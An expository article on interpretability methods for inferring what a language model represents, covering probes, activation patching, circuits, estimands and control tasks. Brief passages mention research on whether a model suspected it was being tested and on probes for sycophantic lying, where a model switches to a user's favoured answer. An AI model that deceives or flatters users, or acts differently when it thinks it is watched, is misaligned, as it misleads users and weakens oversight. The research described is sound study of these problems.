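# Inferring properties of AI models' internal representations that cannot be directly observed

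## What can be read from a model and what has to be inferred

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of a model can record exactly every number it computes. But no single reading shows what a pattern of those numbers means, whether the model relies on the pattern, or whether the model has a belief it has not stated. These properties are latent, meaning that researchers have to infer them. Each inference depends on assumptions about how the property would appear in the numbers. Developers already act on such inferences. For example, Anthropic used them in safety audits of its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, according to its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

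### How a transformer processes text

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 2,880 entries in gpt-oss-120b and 768 in GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model. GPT-2 Small adds a second list of the same length to encode the token's position in the text, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) explains.

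From there the lists pass through a series of layers, 36 in gpt-oss-120b and 12 in GPT-2 Small. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that many researchers now use. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the list at the word "it" can include information from the noun that "it" refers to. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Each part takes in the current list, transforms it and adds the result back. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the original embedding plus the output of every earlier part. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the list at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, software draws a token, and the process starts again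 with the text one token longer.

Weights are the numbers in the model's matrices. Training sets them, and they don't change with the input text. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights and uses about 5.1 billion of them to process each token. Activations are the numbers that the model computes from a particular text. A thousand-token prompt yields about 104 million of them in gpt-oss-120b, even if one records only the residual stream, once per layer.

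### What the numbers leave open

In most sciences, instruments limit what researchers can observe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that in interpretability the observations are exact, the experiments repeat perfectly, and a researcher can intervene at any point in the computation. But features, the field's name for the variables that would explain the model's behaviour, are not among the recorded numbers. Researchers have to posit them, much as physicists posited subatomic particles.

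The architecture gives the individual coordinates of the residual stream no meaning of their own, as Elhage and colleagues noted. If the stream at one position is a vector *h*, a later layer that reads it through a matrix *W* receives *Wh*. Rotating the stream by a matrix *R* and replacing *W* with *WR*ᵀ doesn't change what the layer receives, because *R*ᵀ*R* is the identity and so *WR*ᵀ*Rh* = *Wh*. If one also rotates the embeddings and everything that layers add to the stream, the coordinates of the activations change but the model's outputs stay exactly the same. (This ignores a normalisation step, which one can largely fold into the matrices.) A direction, which is a particular mix of coordinates, might carry meaning, but there are infinitely many directions.

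Trained models don't fully fit this argument. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that individual coordinates do have some special significance in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common algorithm for adjusting weights during training. But knowing that a coordinate is special doesn't reveal what it represents. Single neurons in the feed-forward networks don't help much either, because one neuron often responds to several kinds of feature, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes.

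The length of the list also doesn't determine how many concepts a layer holds. Only 2,880 mutually perpendicular directions fit into the residual stream of gpt-oss-120b, but a network can use more directions if they overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The pressure to do so is strong because each layer typically has four times as many feed-forward neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons on each side outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one.

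One can't tell from the weights alone whether later layers use a direction. Almost any direction overlaps somewhat with the matrices of later layers, and whether the overlap affects the output depends on the text and on everything else in the residual stream. A model's beliefs are even harder to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a model suspected it was in a test, and states outright that a model's underlying beliefs are unobservable.

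### Four claims of rising strength

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this bug with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one describes the model's activations in words and the other rebuilds the activations from those descriptions. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt had reached the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each involving a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the right language well before the reply switched to it, and hardly ever named another foreign one. The team suspected faulty training data and then found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies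 still in the original language.

It is natural to sum this up by saying that the model thought the user was Russian. That sentence bundles together four claims:

1. Information is present. From the activation one can tell, better than by guessing, that the user is a Russian speaker.
2. The model uses it. With a different activation in this respect, the reply would have been different.
3. The model treats the pattern as standing for the user's being a Russian speaker, and not for something else that tends to go along with it.
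4. The model believes that the user is a Russian speaker. (Claims that a model has a certain goal belong at this level too.)

The claims are ordered only by strength. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the meanings of "representation" in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into a similar series, from states that carry information to states that a system uses, and stresses that the later meanings are no more correct than the earlier ones. An engineer who only wants to compare how well two layers preserve their input can stop at the first claim. Researchers go wrong when they collect evidence for one claim and report another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this mistake as common in the field, where researchers report correlations in causal language.

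### Criteria for representation

Philosophers have tried to define what makes an internal state a representation. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that a state R of a system S represents a feature z if four conditions hold, and illustrates them with a paper map of Toronto.

- Information: R carries information about z, as the map does about the streets.
- Exploitability: S can exploit that information. The map's owner can navigate by it, and not just mop up milk with it.
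- Behaviour: exploiting the information enables S's robust z-related behaviour, such as finding the way from any starting point.
- Role: R plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman holds that the four together are sufficient and leaves open whether each is necessary.

The information condition tests only whether information is present. Yetman measures it as mutual information, *I*(R, z) = *H*(R) − *H*(R|z), where *H*(R) is the average surprise at learning R and *H*(R|z) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows z. Any value above zero meets the condition. Baker and colleagues observe that, by this standard, a person's heart rate represents excitement. The Toronto map would also represent the ink that its printer had in stock. A language model meets the condition even more easily. It computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain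 more information about the user than the text did. If the wording reveals something about the user, a good readout of the activations can detect it whether or not the model has inferred anything.

This has misled researchers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a labelled property from activations, to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B. It took the probes' success as evidence of an internal model of the user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a classifier that used only short runs of words and letters from the conversation, without a language model. Both reached an accuracy of 0.98 for age; for education, the probe reached 0.96 and the text classifier 0.97. Llama may well have a model of its user, but these accuracies cannot establish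 that it does. The evidence in the Russian case is somewhat stronger, because the descriptions named the language before any plausible cue had appeared in the prompt.

Information is exploitable if the system that contains it could use it, which requires more than presence but less than actual use. The signals that leave the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain must process them much further before it can act on that identity. Similarly, whether an encrypted file represents its original contents depends on who holds the key. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple. Yetman compares the probe to a child on a scavenger hunt, since an adult can follow any clues the child can. If a simple probe succeeds, later layers could probably use the information too, but the result doesn't show that they do.

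The claim that a model uses a representation is a claim about behaviour and role, and testing it requires intervention. In the Russian case, that would mean altering the part of the activation that goes with "Russian" and checking whether the model replies in English. Swapping "vodka" for "champagne" changed the prompt instead, and showed that the Russian reply did not depend on that one word. The faulty training data explain how the habit arose, but finding them did not involve changing the activation either. The evidence therefore makes it plausible that the model uses the representation, but does not establish it.

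Plausible inferences of this kind can fail. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes experiments in which a cue in the prompt changed language models' decisions. The researchers could recover the cue from the models' activations, almost perfectly along one direction. They tried three ways to show that the models' explanations of their decisions drew on this information. Each produced a seemingly strong result, but in the main analysis of three models, none held up against the control designed for it.

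Successful experiments also support only narrow conclusions. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, when a model declines to answer a harmful request. If a researcher can predict refusal from a layer, she can conclude that refusal is decodable there. If she changes the layer and the refusal rate changes as a result, she can conclude that this edit has this effect under the conditions of the test, but not that she has found the mechanism of refusal.

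Suppose the edit to "Russian" works. The pattern might stand for the user's mother tongue, but it might equally stand for "the reply comes in Russian" or for "this prompt is a translation from Russian", which is what the faulty data would have taught. The three occur together in the transcripts, and removing any of them could bring the reply back to English. This is an instance of what philosophers call Fodor's disjunction problem, which every theory of representation has to face, according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026). If a state stands for whatever sets it off, then a state set off by both Russian speakers and a few English speakers with certain quirks stands for "Russian speaker or English speaker with those quirks", so it can never be wrong.

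One remedy is to look at how later parts of the system use the state. If the pattern stands for the user's native language, editing it should also change which country the model assumes the user lives in, or whether it explains an English idiom. If the pattern stands for the language of the reply, the edit should leave both unchanged. Without some difference of this kind, calling the pattern a "representation" explains little. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) illustrates the philosopher William Ramsey's point with a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Calling the strip a representation explains no more than calling it a reliable relay, unless some system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

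Yetman's role condition rules out some contents. The map does not represent its ink, because its owner does nothing that has to do with ink. But the condition does not settle which content a state has when several matter to behaviour, and Yetman leaves open how a model's states get their content. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, whose criteria Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt, also requires that a representation be able to misrepresent. Yetman rejects this requirement because success does not always depend on accuracy. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else serves a highway driver well, and an accurate map held upside down reliably leads its owner astray. This is a fair objection to defining accuracy by success, but an account of error is still needed, because the interesting charge against Claude is that it was wrong about the user, and only a state with a definite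 content can be wrong.

Meeting the four conditions does not establish that a model has beliefs, and Yetman stays neutral on that question. Yetman points instead to a stricter set of conditions from Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, who look for an internal state that tracks truth. Roughly, the state should be accurate where one would expect the model to know the answer, coherent across related statements, uniform across subjects, and used when the model decides what to write. For example, a belief that the user speaks Russian should weaken when she writes that she grew up in Leeds and knows no Russian, and it should fit the model's other answers about her. Yetman's definition excludes goals because it covers states that are meant to match the world, whereas a goal is a state the world is meant to match.

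### Psychology and brain imaging

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem. They cannot observe extraversion directly, so they infer it from answers and conduct, and have to argue that their questionnaire measures extraversion, a problem known as construct validity. Behaviour alone seldom settles such questions. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have a map in her head, but she may also have tried every street, or kept turning right until she saw the school. Most evidence about machine cognition is still behavioural, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

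Brain imaging measures activity inside the brain, but it leaves the same gap between information being present and being used. From fMRI scans of one region, the fusiform face area, researchers can decode whether a person is looking at a face. As Baker and colleagues explain, this shows that the information is there in a usable form, but not that the brain uses it. A failure to decode proves even less, since the signal may be too local or too brief for the scanner to detect. Recordings from a neural network don't have these limits. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the first advantage over neuroscience that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists is that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like.

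The larger difference between networks and brains is that researchers can copy, rerun and alter a network at will. Suppose a house burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike on the same night. To learn whether either alone would have been enough, someone would have to go back in time, prevent the other and watch. Yetman remarks that researchers effectively have this time machine for models, because they can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else equal, then do the same with another activation. Neuroscientists have partial substitutes, such as magnetic stimulation through the skull, but they can't test the same brain twice in the same state.

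Because researchers can edit a network and rerun it, testing whether it uses a pattern is far easier than it would be in a person. Rerunning helps less with finding out what the pattern represents. Joshi and colleagues describe two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which no amount of looking or weighing will tell apart but which a magnet separates at once. Rerunning a model a thousand times with an uninformative edit is like weighing the filings a thousand times. To find an informative edit, researchers first have to say what the model would do differently if, for example, the pattern represented the user's native language rather than the language of the reply.

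## Stating what is being estimated and on which assumptions

To answer "Does the model represent the user's native language?" by measurement, a researcher first has to name a number whose value would settle the question. Statisticians call this number the estimand, and they call the procedure that approximates it from data the estimator. In the Russian case, one estimand is the accuracy of the best linear classifier that predicts "Russian speaker" from a given layer. Another is the drop in Russian replies when one overwrites that layer with its values from an English speaker's prompt. The classifier could be perfect even if overwriting the layer changes nothing. Joshi and colleagues report that most papers don't state which quantity they estimate, so a word like "mechanism" can refer to different quantities in different papers.

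The estimand also depends on which cases are averaged. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes this point about activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one prompt but replaces some of its activations with those from another prompt. The resulting score is an average over a population of such tests, so changing the population of prompt pairs changes the quantity being estimated.

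### Queries, explanations and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a general way to write such choices down. Its title refers to a 2009 study whose authors put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond. The paper treats an explanation of a network as a simpler stand-in for it, and judges the stand-in by how well it answers questions about the network. An interpretability task then has three parts:

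- μ, a distribution of queries. A query is any well-defined question about the network on a chosen set of inputs, such as what it would output if one set a certain activation to zero. The distribution gives each query its weight.
- *E*, the class of admissible explanations.
- *D*, a measure of the distance between the network's actual answer and the explanation's answer.

If *q*(*N*) is network *N*'s answer to query *q*, and *S*ₑ(*q*) is the answer from explanation *e*, the expected error of *e* is

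*L*(*e*) = the average of *D*(*q*(*N*), *S*ₑ(*q*)) over queries *q* drawn from μ.

The best explanation is the member of *E* with the lowest *L*(*e*). The task is identifiable if only one member reaches that minimum, apart from differences we choose to ignore, such as the length of a direction. Probes and circuits both fit this scheme. A circuit is a part of the network that is thought to produce a behaviour, and researchers usually test it by ablating the rest (replacing it with neutral values).

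| | Probe | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Queries (μ) | Given this activation, what is the label? | Given this prompt, how likely is each next token? |
| Explanations (*E*) | Linear classifiers on one layer | Subsets of the network's connections |
| The explanation's answer | The classifier's guess | The output after ablating everything outside the subset |
| Error (*D*) | 1 for a wrong guess, 0 for a right one | KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match |

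For the probe, *L*(*e*) is the error rate, so the education probe from the previous section, with an accuracy of 0.96, has an estimated *L*(*e*) of 0.04. For the circuit, the possible explanations are subsets of the connections between the components of GPT-2 Small. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 connections, so the number of possible subsets has 9,781 digits. It would be surprising if exactly one of them had the lowest *L*(*e*).

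No choice of μ, *E* and *D* is right for every purpose, and a researcher can choose them to favour a particular explanation. *Dead Salmons* only requires her to report the choice. Once she has made it, the network determines which explanation is best. The choice has to include a level of detail because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, every circuit is trivially a faithful interpretation of itself, and coarser descriptions can be faithful too.

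Whether a task is identifiable depends on the network and on all three choices. If at least one explanation answers every query perfectly, adding queries can eliminate rivals but never introduce them. Narrowing *E* also leaves fewer rivals, but by assumption, without new evidence. When several explanations tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them. A realist who holds that the network runs one particular algorithm, whatever anyone asks about it, may be right but still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm, which is the same requirement as identifiability.

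### Four kinds of failure

*Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways an analysis can go wrong. More data of the same kind reliably helps with only one, estimation error, which comes from limited samples, arbitrary settings and too many tests. Suppose someone checks each of the 2,880 coordinates of gpt-oss-120b's residual stream for a correlation with some label, and accepts every result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If no coordinate is related to the label, about 144 will pass anyway. The salmon's apparent brain activity arose this way. Standard corrections for multiple tests deal with such false positives.

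Misspecification means that even the best admissible explanation fits badly. Its symptom is a minimum of *L*(*e*) that stays high. For example, a model might place the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, while a researcher looks for a single "day" direction. Any direction she picks captures exactly half of the spread between the points, however much data she collects. Joshi and colleagues list mistaking a larger subspace for a single direction as a common error. They add that probes trained on different datasets may then find different directions, each capturing part of the same structure.

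A property is non-identifiable when incompatible explanations of it fit the evidence equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) studies steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to an activation to change the output, for example to make it more polite. If later layers respond to a small change *v* roughly as a matrix *J* would, the effect on the output is *Jv*. Adding any *v*₀ with *Jv*₀ = 0 to *v* leaves this effect unchanged, since *J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the effect on the output which vector is the model's own "politeness" direction.

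Venkatesh and Kurapath also used two methods to extract vectors for five traits from two models. For each trait and model, the two vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). Yet the average scores of the resulting texts differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors that both barely changed the text would give the same result. The proof is sounder, but it assumes that the linear approximation holds and that changes along at least one direction don't affect later layers.

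The last failure is a mismatch between the claim and the estimand. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect on the output passes through one component. That quantity has a single correct value once the model and the intervention are fixed. A researcher who concludes that the mechanism is located in that component is making a different claim. The same measurements may fit several locations, for instance when two pathways can each produce the output alone.

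### Which evidence supports which claim

To detect mismatches of this kind, Joshi and colleagues use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates observation, intervention and counterfactuals. Their refusal example in the previous section covered the first two. Observation showed that refusal was decodable, and intervention showed what one edit did under the test conditions.

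Counterfactual claims are about one particular run. Suppose a model has completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". One could ask whether it would have written "Rome" if layer 5 had held the values it takes for the Colosseum. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching alone cannot answer this, because one also needs a theory of which hidden factors to hold fixed. This seems too strict for a question about the activations themselves, since a researcher can rerun the prompt with only layer 5 replaced. Their objection is stronger for questions about concepts. To say what the model would have written if it had represented the landmark as being in Rome, one has to decide which other activations would also have changed.

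The paper also reports a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, which found that between 47% and 54% used wording stronger than the method supported. Language models annotated the claims, and seven of them agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was. The results depend heavily on how a few verbs are classified. The study's codebook treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while the checklist at the end of the same paper treats it as a claim about association. The codebook also counts interchange interventions, which swap part of an activation between two inputs, as interventional evidence, while the checklist counts them as counterfactual evidence.

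### Dependence on the method and dependence on a model

Two researchers can agree on the estimand and still get different answers because they used different settings. Such an estimate is method-dependent. An estimate is model-dependent if it is correct only under some assumed account of how the property shows up in the activations. ("Model" here means that account, as in "statistical model", and not the AI system.)

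Mahale measured how much conclusions about a circuit depend on the method used to find it. The study used indirect object identification, a standard task in which GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "Anna met Tom, and Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". Mahale searched for the circuit responsible under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. Just under half yielded a circuit that passed the selection rule, and each of these circuits led to a claim about which layers dominate and how widely the circuit spreads. Two combinations picked at random led to different claims 73% of the time. The most common claim was that the circuit is widely distributed and in early layers, and the second most common was that it is sparse and in late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the claims differed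 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits. The study covers one model and one task, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

Researchers often check a result by repeating the analysis with several random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines cross-seed agreement as the average similarity of results across all pairs of runs, and rightly classes it as a measure of stability. Cross-seed agreement covers only part of method dependence. In Mahale's study, where the seed determined which prompts were sampled, fixing the seed lowered the rate of conflicting claims from 73.2% to 73.1%, while fixing the score used to evaluate circuits lowered it to 59.4%.

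Repeating an analysis with different random seeds does not reduce model dependence, because every run shares the same assumption. Suppose a researcher trains ten probes for "Russian speaker", each with a different seed, on transcripts in which Russian speakers always receive Russian replies. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has one best solution, so training will produce the same direction all ten times. The results would be just as consistent if that direction represented the language of the reply. To distinguish the two, she needs transcripts in which Russian speakers receive English replies.

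The same can happen with interventions, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show with a little algebra. Let *a* and *b* be the outputs of two attention heads, the second of which depends on the first through *b* = *ma* + *c*, and let *a*₀ be the normal value of *a*. If one patches the first head, the second recomputes, so *b* = *ma* + *c* still holds. If one patches the second head, the first stays at *a*₀. Now take any theory of how the heads determine the output and add the term

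(*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *c*).

In each experiment, one of the two factors is zero, so the old and new theories make identical predictions for every patch of a single head. Their predictions differ when both heads change. Adding prompts and seeds to the single-head experiments only adds points where the predictions match. In real models, the relation between heads is not exactly linear, so single-head patches usually do constrain the extra term, but only weakly. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, patching both heads' layers at once made the corresponding term more than ten times as visible.

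### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

Economists who claim a causal effect usually have to state the assumptions that allow them to infer it from their data. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. They list the assumptions behind four families of methods: patching, probing, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and causal abstraction. SAEs are networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Causal abstraction matches the variables of a simple algorithm to parts of a network's activations.

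| Method | Assumptions | Why the usual score doesn't test them |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components include every causal pathway; patching does not activate a dormant parallel one; the behavioural score reflects the property of interest | A patch can have its effect through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| SAEs | The dictionary recovers the model's own features; these don't split into simpler ones; each stands for one concept; none that matters is missing | Steering with a feature shows that it has an effect, not that the dictionary is the right one |
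| Causal abstraction | The match between algorithm and network survives intervention; the search has found a real match and not a statistical artefact | A flexible search can reach a high score with a spurious match |
| Probing with ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects the concept | Ablation may have no effect because the concept is spread more widely |

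How many of these assumptions a paper needs depends on its claim. If patching a head changes the answer through a dormant pathway, a paper can still correctly claim that the patch changes the answer, but not that the head is how the model finds it.

Lin and Liu also checked whether papers disclose such assumptions. In ten well-known papers, a single coder found no section devoted to them, though six papers discussed them in part. Eight of the ten relied fully or partly on a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the behaviour, instead of stating assumptions. Lin and Liu then expanded the audit to 30 papers and two coders, who also found no such section. This second result is weak evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication data, which would rarely reveal a section of the main text. They also agreed poorly on how far papers disclosed their assumptions,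 with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how the coders' disagreements are resolved. Lin and Liu chose both samples deliberately and do not use them to estimate rates for the whole field. The evidence that disclosure is rare therefore comes mainly from the first ten papers. Disclosure matters however rare it is, because a reader cannot judge a causal claim without knowing what it assumes.

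Lin and Liu concede that such sections could turn into boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to look for assumptions that some finding could contradict.

### A disclosure for one claim

Lin and Liu ask authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, and number the assumptions with the reasons for believing them. They also ask authors to test at least one assumption or say what would count against it, and to explain what happens to the conclusion if the assumptions fail. They sketch such a disclosure for the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification, where "S-Inhibition" heads steer attention away from the repeated name and "Name Mover" heads copy the other name into the answer. With later results added, the disclosure could read as follows.

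1. **Claim.** Causal: on sentences of this type, GPT-2 Small finds the right name by means of the listed heads.
2. **Strategy.** Activation patching. The estimand is the average change in the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one, over a stated set of prompt pairs.
3. **Assumptions.** (a) The circuit contains every pathway that matters. If the model still found the name after ablation of the whole circuit, this would be false. (b) Patching does not activate a dormant pathway. Activations far outside their normal range after a patch would be a warning sign. (c) The difference in scores captures the behaviour. This is plausible because the model prefers whichever name scores higher. (d) A head's effect stays about the same when another head changes.
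4. **Test.** Kadu and colleagues tested (d) for one pair of heads. Changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover head's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met its size criteria in all eight sentence templates. They call the result exploratory, partly because a comparison with control heads remains unresolved.
5. **If the assumptions fail.** Without (a), the heads are one route to the answer among several. Without (b), the patches change the answer but may not show how the model normally finds it. Without (c), the claim covers the scores and not the behaviour. Without (d), one cannot use effects measured separately to predict what happens when several heads change. Given Mahale's results, any statement about which layers contain the circuit applies only to the reported ablation method, score and circuit size.

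## Estimating a property with labelled examples

If researchers know the right answer for some inputs, they can train a probe to predict it from the model's activations, then test the probe on labelled inputs left out of training. This is simple and takes little compute, but the score is hard to interpret, because the text, the labels or the probe itself can produce a high score even if the model's own processing contributes nothing.

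### Training a linear probe

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Like most such studies, theirs had four steps.

1. Choose a layer and a position. The team recorded the residual stream at every fifth layer of Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, and settled on layer 33. Because a statement spans many tokens, they averaged its activations, which gave one vector *h* of 8,192 numbers per statement.
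2. Collect labelled activations. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, wrote about 1,200 statements for each of four kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical and fictional), half of them true and half false. A fifth set, about ethical behaviour, came from an existing dataset.
3. Fit the probe. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes the probability *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)). Training looks for the direction *w* and the number *b* that give the right labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights.
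4. Test the probe on examples that played no part in the fitting. The team split the data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test.

Within each kind of truth, the probes had an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a quantity such as latitude, a linear probe uses *w*·*h* + *b* directly as its prediction, and researchers usually report *R*², the share of the variation that the predictions account for.

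A linear probe's score estimates how well a linear function of one layer's activations predicts the label on texts like those in the dataset. Using the score to infer the property assumes that the property appears as a direction in those activations. The score also depends on several choices the researcher makes.

### What the score depends on

A probe's high score on data like its training data doesn't show that the layer was a good choice. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they almost always scored false statements higher than true ones. The direction in these layers may track whether the words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do even in "Paris is not the capital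 of France". Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

The labels may not record the property researchers want to study. To study sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked a model science questions, then asked them again with an invented biography of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a certain answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled the new answer a lie. But a model that switches because it takes an expert's disagreement as evidence isn't lying, so even a probe that predicted these labels perfectly could be detecting deference rather than lying.

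The dataset matters because its wording can give the answer away, as it did for the probes of users' age and education. *How High Is 0.6?* proposes to place each score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that one can get from a simple description of the input, which the researcher has to specify. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

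*U* = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The paper applies this to well-known probes that predict the coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations. For places around the world, counts of short letter sequences in their names give a baseline *R*² of 0.61. The probes close 63% to 77% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the letters alone don't explain their success. For places in New York City, the baseline is 0.33, and the probes scored 0.22 on the 7-billion-weight model and 0.36 on the 70-billion-weight one. These scores are not evidence that the models contain a map of the city, because borough names and address numbers would predict the locations about as well.

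The ceiling can also change with the test data. The same paper describes small transformers that learned to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. When the test data changed, the new data contained less information about one internal quantity, and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's *R*² for that quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but *U* rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the drop in *R*² did not indicate a worse representation.

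### Control tasks and description length

A powerful probe can learn a task by itself, as long as the activations preserve which word is which. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 that linguists use for parts of speech, and kept it the same in every sentence. The language model cannot have learned anything about these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang's measure of how much a probe learns by itself, selectivity, is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Lower selectivity means the probe could be learning more of the task by itself.

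On ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The difference, 26.0, is the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its slightly higher accuracy on real parts of speech may reflect a greater capacity to memorise. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4.

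*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task doesn't resemble language, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In the control task, a word always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise the tags and guess the most frequent one for unfamiliar words. On this view, a low control score usefully shows that a probe is bad at memorising, but it doesn't measure how much the activations reveal about grammar.

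*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch uncompressed, and both train the same probe on it. Alice encodes the next batch with the probe so that Bob can decode it with his copy. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels are sent. A label to which the current probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to send, so the total is small if the probe learns the pattern from few examples.

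Description length can distinguish real tags from random ones when accuracy does not. On ELMo's input embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers predicted random tags with 96.3% accuracy and real tags with 93.7%. But the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and only 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on these embeddings. The random tags had higher accuracy in eight of them, but never a shorter description length.

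A model may not use a pattern even if the pattern is easy to extract from it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of other sentences from these models with 78% to 83% accuracy, about as well as from models that had seen both tenses. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word embeddings. With random initial embeddings, it was only a little above 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased an easily decodable property from a model without harming the model's word predictions.

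Researchers still use control tasks, but now often adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can do from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had picked up some difference between states at the same position.

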